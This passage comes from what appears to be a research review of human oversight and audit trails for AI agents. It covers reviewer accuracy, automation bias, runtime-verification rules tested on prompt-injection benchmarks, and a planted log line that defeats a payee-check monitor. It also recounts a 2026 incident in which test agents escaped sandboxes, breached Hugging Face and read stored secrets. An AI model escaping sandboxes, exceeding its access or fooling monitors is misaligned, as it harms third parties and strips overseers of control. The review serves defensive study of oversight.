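In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the sound actions.

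| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong actions | 7 hits | 3 misses |
| 990 sound actions | About 50 false alarms | About 940 correct approvals |

Only about one stop in eight is justified, so each error caught comes with about seven false alarms. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless stop. A fraudulent payment probably meets that test, but a wrong prescription might not, because needless refusals can harm patients too.

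The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of this reviewer's performance. She judges 94.8 per cent of the actions correctly, but a colleague who approved everything unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, makes the same point about predicting crime. If fewer than 5 per cent of people arrested reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95 per cent accurate.

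Signal detection theory also separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong actions from sound ones, called sensitivity, from how much suspicion she needs before she stops one, called her threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the reviewer in the example, d′ = 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. If her sensitivity stays the same and only her threshold changes, the results look like this:

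| Threshold | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound actions stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops anything slightly odd | 9 | About 185 |
| As in the example | 7 | About 50 |
| Stops only what looks clearly wrong | About 4 | About 10 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's impressions of sound and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width. Telling reviewers to be more careful may only move them up this table, where they catch two more errors but also stop 135 more sound actions. Catching more errors while stopping fewer sound actions requires higher sensitivity, which might come from better information, training or more time per case. An error that the reviewer notices too late to prevent the harm counts as a miss.

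### Judges who can overrule a risk score

Criminal courts in the United States have used risk scores for decades, and judges are free to ignore them. Most of the scores come from simple statistical formulas. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine factors to estimate the risks of releasing a defendant before trial.

The strongest evidence is a randomised field trial with a sample of 1,891, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first of its kind. In the treatment group, judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the control group, they decided without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend, or were needlessly strict with people who did not. The result was the same across gender and race.

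A null result does not rule out a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size and the outcome occurred in about 30 per cent of cases, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of four percentage points about half the time. The 70 per cent figure is also weak evidence that the tool influenced judges, because they would have reached many of the same decisions without it.

The trial measured whether the PSA improved judges' decisions, but an institution whose agent acts unless somebody stops it needs to know whether human oversight improves the agent's decisions. A further analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues comes closer to answering this. It compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges acting alone, and found that the PSA made more errors and that its recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh. The judges' freedom to depart from the tool was therefore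 probably valuable in that court.

Judges in Virginia may have done harm by departing from a tool's advice. The state introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations. In the study's simulation, following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. Judges' leniency tended to vary with an offender's age, marital status or employment, and they gave longer sentences to black offenders. The influence of the recommendations also declined over time.

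Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take that decline as evidence against automation bias, since judges who had become dependent on the tool would have followed it more. The decline is good evidence against growing dependence in Virginia, but it does not show that the judges became better at spotting the tool's mistakes. They may have grown less interested in advice that was often sound. A sentence depends on retribution and deterrence as well as risk, so a departure from the score is not necessarily an error.

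Some judges seem to overrule algorithms well. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose files showed violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. An average over all reviewers can therefore hide that some people's overrides help while others' do damage.

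False alarms are hard to measure in court because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) worked around this by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for detention but were no better at identifying whom to detain.

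### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on people checking an AI model they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiments' questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and grammar in Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right 75 per cent of the time, so a participant who always accepted it would have scored 0.75.

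In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.71, which was significantly below the model's 0.75. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies had no detectable effect.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the others, but the main test showed no significant overall benefit. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. This suggests a simple addition to an approval gate. The screen could show reviewers the best case against an action beside the case for it. An institution would have to test whether this also makes reviewers block more actions that should go ahead.

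The other experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. One group also received research suggestions from the model.

| Group | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | Control group, about half of 106 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
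| The same, with research suggestions | The rest of the 106 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Online research only | 10, recruited separately | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4's answers alone | None | 0.75 | None |

Twenty minutes of research per question produced scores no better than accepting every answer unread. Scores in the control group also varied little, as would be expected if most people accepted nearly every answer and so scored close to 0.75. The ten people who worked without the model's answers had much more varied scores. Two of them scored about 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. This is a hint that seeing the model's answer can hold back a capable researcher, but the group is too small to show how often that happens.

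Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. Similarly, if an engineer reviewing a line-failure study confirms that the line number, the hour and the demand forecast are right, she may feel surer of the result without having checked the switch positions that make it wrong.

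The research suggestions came from the model whose answer was in doubt, and experts judged only about 40 per cent of them likely to help. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (0.72 compared with 0.74). The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and began paying $15 for each correct answer.

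These models are several generations old. A newer one would probably get more of the questions right, but its answers would not necessarily be easier to check. Participants in the chat experiment often caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself, and reviewers could not catch an error this way if the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

### Why studies of automation bias disagree

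Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate, because they list one study twice and the groups they describe add up to ten. The pattern is still informative:

| Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Online workers judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether an offender would reoffend | Automation bias in five studies |
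| People with relevant expertise, on a task unlike their work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic | Automation bias in two studies |
| Experts on a task that matched their real work | Much weaker automation bias in three studies, none in four |

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the advice. Online workers paid per task earn more by finishing quickly, and nobody is harmed if they misjudge a fictional offender. A radiologist knows enough to disagree with a machine, and a real patient bears the consequences of a mistake. If so, the experiments with online workers partly reflect low motivation and overstate how readily a grid engineer would accept a bad recommendation.

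The explanation fits the evidence from judges, but it remains untested. Expertise, motivation and familiarity with the task changed together across these studies, so comparing them cannot show which of the three matters. Most of the studies that found a bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same task and the same wrong advice, and pay some people in each group for accuracy.

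Experts can also rely too heavily on AI. Several papers in the survey found that people rely more on an AI when a task is complex or tiring, or when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. They make better use of it when they commit to a view first. An approval gate normally shows the recommendation immediately. For a rare and serious action, such as opening a switch on a heavily loaded line, it would be reasonable to ask the engineer to state what she expects the study to show before she sees the result. Asking this for every routine request would take too much time.

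### People who supervise agents at work

Most of these experiments involved a single answer or score. An agent carries out a series of actions, and the evidence on people who supervise one is newer and mostly descriptive. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

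- limiting the agent in advance, for example with a list of things it must never delete
- planning the task with the agent and breaking it into small pieces
- watching the agent as it works
- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most reviewed the finished code instead, partly because they had split the work into pieces that the agent completed quickly. To spot trouble mid-task, they relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. In these cases, the only dependable way to override an agent during a run was to end the run. When one developer tried to redirect an agent that had gone wrong, it did not get back on track, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

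Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work, treating its plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both save time but fail in the cases that matter most, when the agent has departed from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake. Several developers found it harder to review code they had not written, and each time the agent made a correction, developers had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

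Developers checked agents' work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. This evidence comes from interviews with experienced users at well-resourced companies, so it shows only what such people say they do. The interviews did not measure the share of errors developers caught, and developers could not report the errors they had missed.

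Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied oversight over a longer period. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also did not know whether their comments changed anything.

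In week nine, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting cases and a way to message students. They also used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions. The tutors liked the filter and the contact with colleagues, but still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the missing link between a reviewer's intervention and its effect.

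If reviewers use the filter to pick the most interesting conversations to audit, their findings do not represent the rest, so an institution would still need to assign some cases at random. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether the happier tutors were also better at catching them.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases.

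### Whether a duty of oversight gives false comfort

In a 2022 paper on rules that require people to oversee government algorithms, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green disputed the common legal assumption that a human overseer is a safeguard. He argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that these rules require, and that the rules make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An institution might then buy a system it would otherwise have rejected, and blame the overseer when the system fails.

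Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to agents and add that supervision wears down the supervisor. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The person overseeing an agent is often also the person using it, and wants the task finished.
2. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can study them.
3. After many harmless requests, the person stops reading closely before approving.
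4. Because the agent does the work, the person loses both the skill to judge it and a clear picture of the current situation.
5. When a serious error finally comes, the person is poorly placed to notice it or take over.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the fourth step in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train later models. If tired reviewers approve bad actions, those models could learn that such actions are acceptable.

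The argument is plausible, but some of its steps have better support than others. The limits of attention are well established, and the developers' shortcuts are consistent with the argument. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and none of the studies above measured the same supervisors before and after months of overseeing agents. Virginia's risk assessment also lost influence, which doesn't fit a simple account in which people defer more and more.

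Mitchell and colleagues support keeping human oversight and propose deliberate pauses at important points, screens that help people who have lost track of a task catch up, job rotation, and regular practice at doing the work without the agent.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but argue that it can work if an institution designs the overseer's job deliberately. They measure success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies faulty outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

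By this standard, the reviewer in the 1,000-action example achieves error detection, because she cuts the errors that take effect from ten to three. She achieves synergy only if the harm she prevents outweighs the harm from about 50 needless stops. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments did not achieve synergy, because they did no better than the model alone.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues and the organisers of the grading workshops both draw on this work. The examples here apply the conditions to an engineer who approves switching actions.

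| Condition | Meaning | How the engineer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens | The command has already reached the switch |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a problem | The screen omits the age of the switch positions |
| Self-control | She is in command of her own actions | She is exhausted at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Her manager rewards her for approving quickly |

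Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time review from slower checks of the whole system, such as a developer looking for a decline in accuracy over many cases. Someone with a month of records can see that an assistant now chooses the wrong forecast twice as often as it did in March, but a single reviewer cannot. The framework came out of a research seminar and has not been tested as a whole, so an institution can use it to find a missing condition but not to show that meeting all of them is enough.

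Both sides agree that naming an overseer proves little and that institutions should provide time, information and training. They disagree about how often institutions can meet these conditions when agents work quickly and in large numbers. The freelancers had time, motivation and internet access but did not improve on the model's accuracy, which supports the sceptics in cases where the reviewer knows little about the subject. The stronger judges show that some experts with relevant information can improve on a machine. An institution should therefore have to show that its own reviewers catch errors before it counts their review as a safeguard, and should rely on prevention or fixed limits where they do not.

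### Long shifts and rare failures

Laboratory studies make errors common because they would otherwise need too many trials. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and participants knew that some answers would be wrong. The main task in the chat experiment took a median of 29 minutes. In practice, an engineer might approve sound proposals for months before a dangerous one appears at night.

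When errors are rare, they are harder for a reviewer to catch, and her performance is harder to measure. A reviewer who checks 200 actions a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, meets about one error in a five-day week. If she catches 70 per cent of errors, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 errors, or more than a year and a half of work. The institution would also need another way to find the errors she missed. A high approval rate in a live product does not show whether she is catching errors, since it could result from a good agent or a careless reviewer.

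Averages can also hide fatigue. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors over a shift might catch 85 per cent in the first half and 55 per cent in the second. Detecting this requires a record of when each decision was made and how long the reviewer had been on duty. The tutors' study lasted long enough for boredom to develop, but it had no known errors, so it could not test whether boredom led people to miss more of them. None of the studies described here combines long shifts, rare failures and a reliable count of what people missed.

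As in a trial of a supervisory agent, an institution can speed up the measurement by inserting known errors among the real proposals and blocking them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. This method still tends to overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. If one proposal in 50 is a planted error, she sees mistakes about twenty times as often as in ordinary work and has more reason to stay alert. A control-room simulator could run full shifts with only one or two failures in each, though engineers who know that the grid is simulated may behave differently. Mylonas and colleagues could include such failures in their planned operator study and vary how far into the shift they occur.

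## Measurements of existing logs and surveys of practice

An auditor could not tell from most of the agent logs researchers have examined whether anyone approved an action, or how long before the action they approved it. The logs come mainly from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the code researchers have scanned comes from open-source projects. Both are easier to obtain than the internal records of a bank or grid operator, which could be better or worse.

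### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues report an automated scan of six public agent projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Gorilla, CodeAct, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 269 (44 per cent) of them as critical. About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it, so a planted instruction could lead the agent to run a harmful command.

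The scanner in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reads an agent's source code and configuration files without running the agent. It traces values from where they enter a tool to any dangerous operation, such as executing text as code, and checks whether anything makes them safe on the way. It also looks for passwords left in files and for settings that give an agent too much access to a computer.

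On 22 test samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. If the same share of findings were false alarms in the six projects, about 80 of the 617 findings would be wrong. The real share could be higher, because the team chose samples that contained vulnerabilities, and ordinary code has more harmless material that a scanner could flag by mistake. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier.

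Even if the findings are correct, they are only indirect evidence about audit trails, because a tool's security does not determine whether it logs its calls. Nian and colleagues argue that poor security and poor auditability are connected, because unchecked inputs make records of a tool's actions untrustworthy, and nobody can assign responsibility when agents do not verify each other's identity. This connection makes poor auditability more likely, but the scan did not measure auditability, so their claim that the findings are a lower bound on the problem is too strong.

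The six projects are also weak evidence about regulated institutions. Some are research software, such as Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench, which tests agents on machine-learning experiments. A more direct scan would check whether the code logs each tool call, provides a place for approvals and fixes the version of each component. Nian and colleagues list predicting such gaps from code as an open problem.

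### Approvals and times in recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked published logs from three security benchmarks against rules, without rerunning any agent. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that together cause harm. R-Judge is a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

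The researchers turned each relevant tool call into an event and passed the events to MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against formal rules. One rule was:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "always", ∀a means "for every action a", and ♦ means "at some earlier time". The rule permits a destructive action, such as a deletion, only after an approval. Four similar rules covered payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing settings or devices. In one STAC run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then deleted the entry. MonPoly raised no alarm, because the approval came before the deletion.

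Few runs contained such an event. The researchers first searched the agents' tool names for words such as "approve" or "confirm". They then searched users' messages for some benchmarks, and added a fourth benchmark, τ-bench, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Runs | User messages per run (mean) | Runs with an approval among the tool calls | Runs where the user gave permission before the critical action |
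|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 2.61 | 6 (1.2%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| R-Judge | 571 | Not reported | 2 (0.4%) | Not reported |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 7.08 | 0 | 1,039 (52.5%) |

AgentDojo's count is zero because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes. In STAC, the user speaks again, and 39 runs contain words that clearly grant permission. Nearly all of those words come too late to authorize the harmful step, because the attacks work by inserting that step without returning to the user.

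τ-bench consists of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. About 89 per cent of its runs include a change. Of those, roughly 59 per cent have a recognisable approval first. In the rest, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the search may have missed the user's wording. A language model plays the user in τ-bench, so the figure does not show how often people approve. It does show that approvals appear in a log when the procedure calls for them. The Greek grid prototype likewise recorded its approvals.

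None of the three security benchmarks recorded when events happened. Their logs preserve only the order of events, so an auditor can check that consent came before a data export but not that the consent was still valid. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own example logs with times to show the difference. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The three benchmarks also omitted the system's state before and after an action, which an auditor would need to replay a study on a digital twin.

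### What the missing fields cost

Where there are no approvals, a rule that requires one can only flag every action of a risky type. The five rules caught 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). They were worst at telling the two apart in banking, where they caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve moving money. The rates depend on how the researchers sorted tools into types. When the tools were sorted in other ways, the rules flagged between 26.0 and 43.9 per cent of harmless runs.

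More informative logs allow more selective rules. Some AgentDojo runs record earlier payments, so a rule can flag a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's history. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule cut alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks caught from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

An attacker could defeat the improved rule by writing to the log. The researchers added one line to the text that the agent had read, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker as a known payee. The rule then missed 94 per cent of the 403 transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent had made. After the fix, the planted line had no effect. Both versions gave identical results on the original logs, so an institution that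 tested only on ordinary records would not have discovered the flaw. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the fix.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event carry twelve fields:

- time, session and actor
- tool, action, object and recipient
- the source of the information, and how far the system trusts that source
- an identifier for the approval
- the state before and after the action

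The software around the agent already has most of this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. An approval field will still be empty if nobody has a chance to approve.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Investigators often know that a run failed but still have to find the step that caused the failure. The 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the paper's three original methods identified the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases.

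Methods have improved since. *DeFA* (2026) traces a failure back through the events that each step depended on. Of the methods compared on Who&When, it was the most accurate at identifying both the responsible agent and the responsible step. It has to infer the dependencies because ordinary logs do not record them.

Better records may help more than better analysis. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with 120 planted faults, a backward search found the exact step in 98.3 per cent of runs with full records, compared with 10.8 per cent for the same kind of search with a standard log format that many monitoring products use. When used to detect violations, the standard log also led to false alarms on 35 per cent of 120 faultless runs, mostly because it kept no lasting record of approvals for sensitive actions. Removing approvals and saved-state identifiers from the full records reduced the search's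 success rate to 65.0 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the 14.2 per cent, because a planted fault has a known location.

Identifying where a real failure began can require judgement. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) studied software repairs that passed their tests but left a security weakness. The mistake rarely began at the step that changed the code. Judges agreed more often on the kind of mistake than on the exact step, and agreed least when the record contained only the final file. If experts disagree about the correct step, no method for finding it can score close to 100 per cent. A reliable finding that the assistant misread the request may be more useful to a regulator than a disputed step number.

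### Recovering responsibility from text alone

Sometimes an investigator has only the final document, for instance because somebody pasted several agents' work into an email. For such cases, Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which hides statistical signals in the text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely its model is to choose certain words. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the text, scores each passage against every key, and looks for points where the best match changes.

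In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of words or parts of words to the right agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, but that order does not show which agent sent messages to which.

The method scored 21.5 to 24.5 per cent on text without any agent identifiers, which looks much weaker. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The measure may be stricter than simple guessing, since other methods scored far below that level, but the score is still too low to support a finding against anyone.

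The method would be even less useful for numbers from a simulator, because it depends on the model having a choice of words, and a model that copies a line loading of 97.3 per cent from a digital twin has none. To trace that number, an auditor needs a record of the calculation.

### Whether a record answers the question

Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tests how often a simple check would accept a log that lacks the evidence for a particular decision. Each of its 64 synthetic cases contains a record of one decision by an agent, in one of eight formats, such as a trace of tool calls, a ledger or a log of policy checks. Software then damages the records in controlled ways. For each case, a scoring method has to judge whether the remaining evidence establishes eight things:

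- who acted
- under what authority
- what the action was
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which resources it touched
- what else was happening in the run
- how well somebody can verify all this

Solozobov compares methods by how often they overclaim, or accept a record as sufficient when it is not. A method that accepted any case with a trace overclaimed in 75 per cent of cases, and one that accepted any case with a ledger did so in 50 per cent. A third method, which checked for each of the eight properties separately, never overclaimed and had an average accuracy of 56.25 per cent.

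The high rates result largely from the benchmark's design. If software deletes the approver's name from a trace but leaves the trace in place, a method that checks only for a trace will accept it. The percentages therefore describe these 64 cases, not the logs of real institutions. A method could also avoid overclaims by rejecting every record. The 56.25 per cent shows that even the careful method often misjudged what a record could prove. Solozobov also devised the model of evidence behind that method, and the benchmark's correct answers come from how it was constructed, not from human auditors.

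Solozobov's review of commercial and open-source products is closer to current practice. It covers eight product areas, including permission controls, cost limits and tools that detect changes in an agent's behaviour. Products kept a complete record of each decision in only one area, software that replays past authorisation decisions under changed rules. Products in six areas kept a partial record. No product could reconstruct what an agent would have decided under a different policy. Solozobov suggests that vendors build features customers can see every day and neglect those that matter only after a failure. The review is not based on a systematic search, but its conclusion is consistent with the missing fields in the benchmark logs.

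### Whether written rules and overrides take effect

Software often does not enforce the written limits on an agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which Shah and Kathrotia cite, examined the standing instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Between 84 and 96 per cent of the security rules in these files had no matching control in the software, so nothing would have stopped an agent from breaking them.

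*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three frameworks that developers use to build agents. It found that all three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values the agent enters unless a developer adds that check. Without it, a bank's agent with access to a payment tool could enter any amount.

Instructions can also disappear when software summarises a long conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints survived. Storing the constraints separately preserved most of them.

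When a person stops an agent and deletes its last steps, the server running the model may keep its intermediate calculations for the deleted text, and these can affect later decisions. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested seven open-weight model families and found that the stored calculations changed a later decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The tests were designed to expose the fault, so this figure is not its frequency in ordinary use. The deleted text was no longer in the request, so a log of what the model received would not have shown the cause. Clearing the stored calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open after the interruption.

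An engineer who rejects the grid assistant's plan would reasonably assume that the plan no longer influences the assistant. To make sure that is true, the operator could start a new session after every override and log the session's identifier.

### People's decisions in live use

Solozobov reports Anthropic's data on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works between a user message and the next reply. The 99.9th percentile, which only about one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026. Such long runs are rare, but they matter for oversight because an agent can take many actions in 45 minutes. Duration alone does not show whether users were watching, had approved the actions beforehand, or could have interrupted.

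In a 2026 study that Solozobov cites, software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed SWE-bench, an automated test. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, so maintainers might have rejected much of the code these developers accepted. The gap measures disagreement as well as error, since maintainers can reject working code that is hard to read or does not suit the project.

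A supervisor comparing institutions would need separate counts of approvals, refusals, interruptions, later corrections and unreviewed actions. An approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because a user who lets the agent run without asking for approval creates no approvals. If routine actions were moved out of the review queue, the approval rate could also fall even though supervision had become looser.

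### Surveys of adoption

Surveys disagree widely about how many organisations use agents. Solozobov lists estimates for agents in production, meaning in regular use and not merely on trial:

| Survey | Share |
|---|---|
| LangChain | 57.3% |
| Forrester | 24% |
| Deloitte | 11% |
| MIT Project NANDA | 5% |
| Capgemini, at scale | 2% |

Much of the difference comes from the definition of production. The choice of respondents probably matters too. LangChain makes software for building agents, so many of its 1,340 respondents are likely to use agents already. Several of the other figures come from consultancies that sell advice on AI. None of these numbers is a good estimate for banks, hospitals or public agencies.

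They also don't show how many institutions let agents act without approval, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. A hospital whose agent searches guidelines and a bank whose agent issues refunds without approval could both report having an agent in production.

Published research does not fill this gap, since the evidence that Bilal and colleagues reviewed was more limited for agents that change systems. Institutions therefore have the least published experience to draw on when deciding whether to give an agent write access, which is the decision that carries the most risk.

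IOSCO's planned review of governance and recordkeeping could produce better figures on securities firms if IOSCO asks about individual tools instead of whole products. For each tool, a firm could state whether the agent may use it to change anything outside itself, whether a person must approve first, and how many actions people stopped in the past year. IOSCO could then ask the firm to produce the full record of one randomly chosen action, because a firm may report in good faith that it keeps an audit trail and discover that the approval is missing only when it retrieves a record.

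## What incident investigations could and could not reconstruct

In the best-documented cases, there was evidence that an automated system had gone wrong before anyone understood it, sometimes weeks before. Three of the cases below became public between July and September 2026 and involved agents under test at two AI companies that had entered other organisations' computers. The fourth is a trading failure from 2012 that a regulator investigated in full. For each case, this section covers what the records contained, who found the problem and when, what investigators could reconstruct, who could have stopped the system, and what remained unknown.

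### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no open route to the internet. Agents reached the internet through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

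| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline |
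| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Another alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

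Monitoring led responders to the right test on 27 June. The on-call staff could have had the run stopped but judged this unnecessary. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

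The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the breach, so the company discovered its role in the breach while investigating something else. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, during which agents took control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. The override did not meet the time condition, because OpenAI detected the activity too late to protect Hugging Face and then did not decide to intervene soon enough to protect some of its own systems.

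Stopping all the work took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version in use and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task. By default, it also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the run of 27 June would probably have stopped.

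OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this judgement in hindsight, and the claim doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor raises or whether staff would have acted on the real alert.

### How two sets of records identified the source

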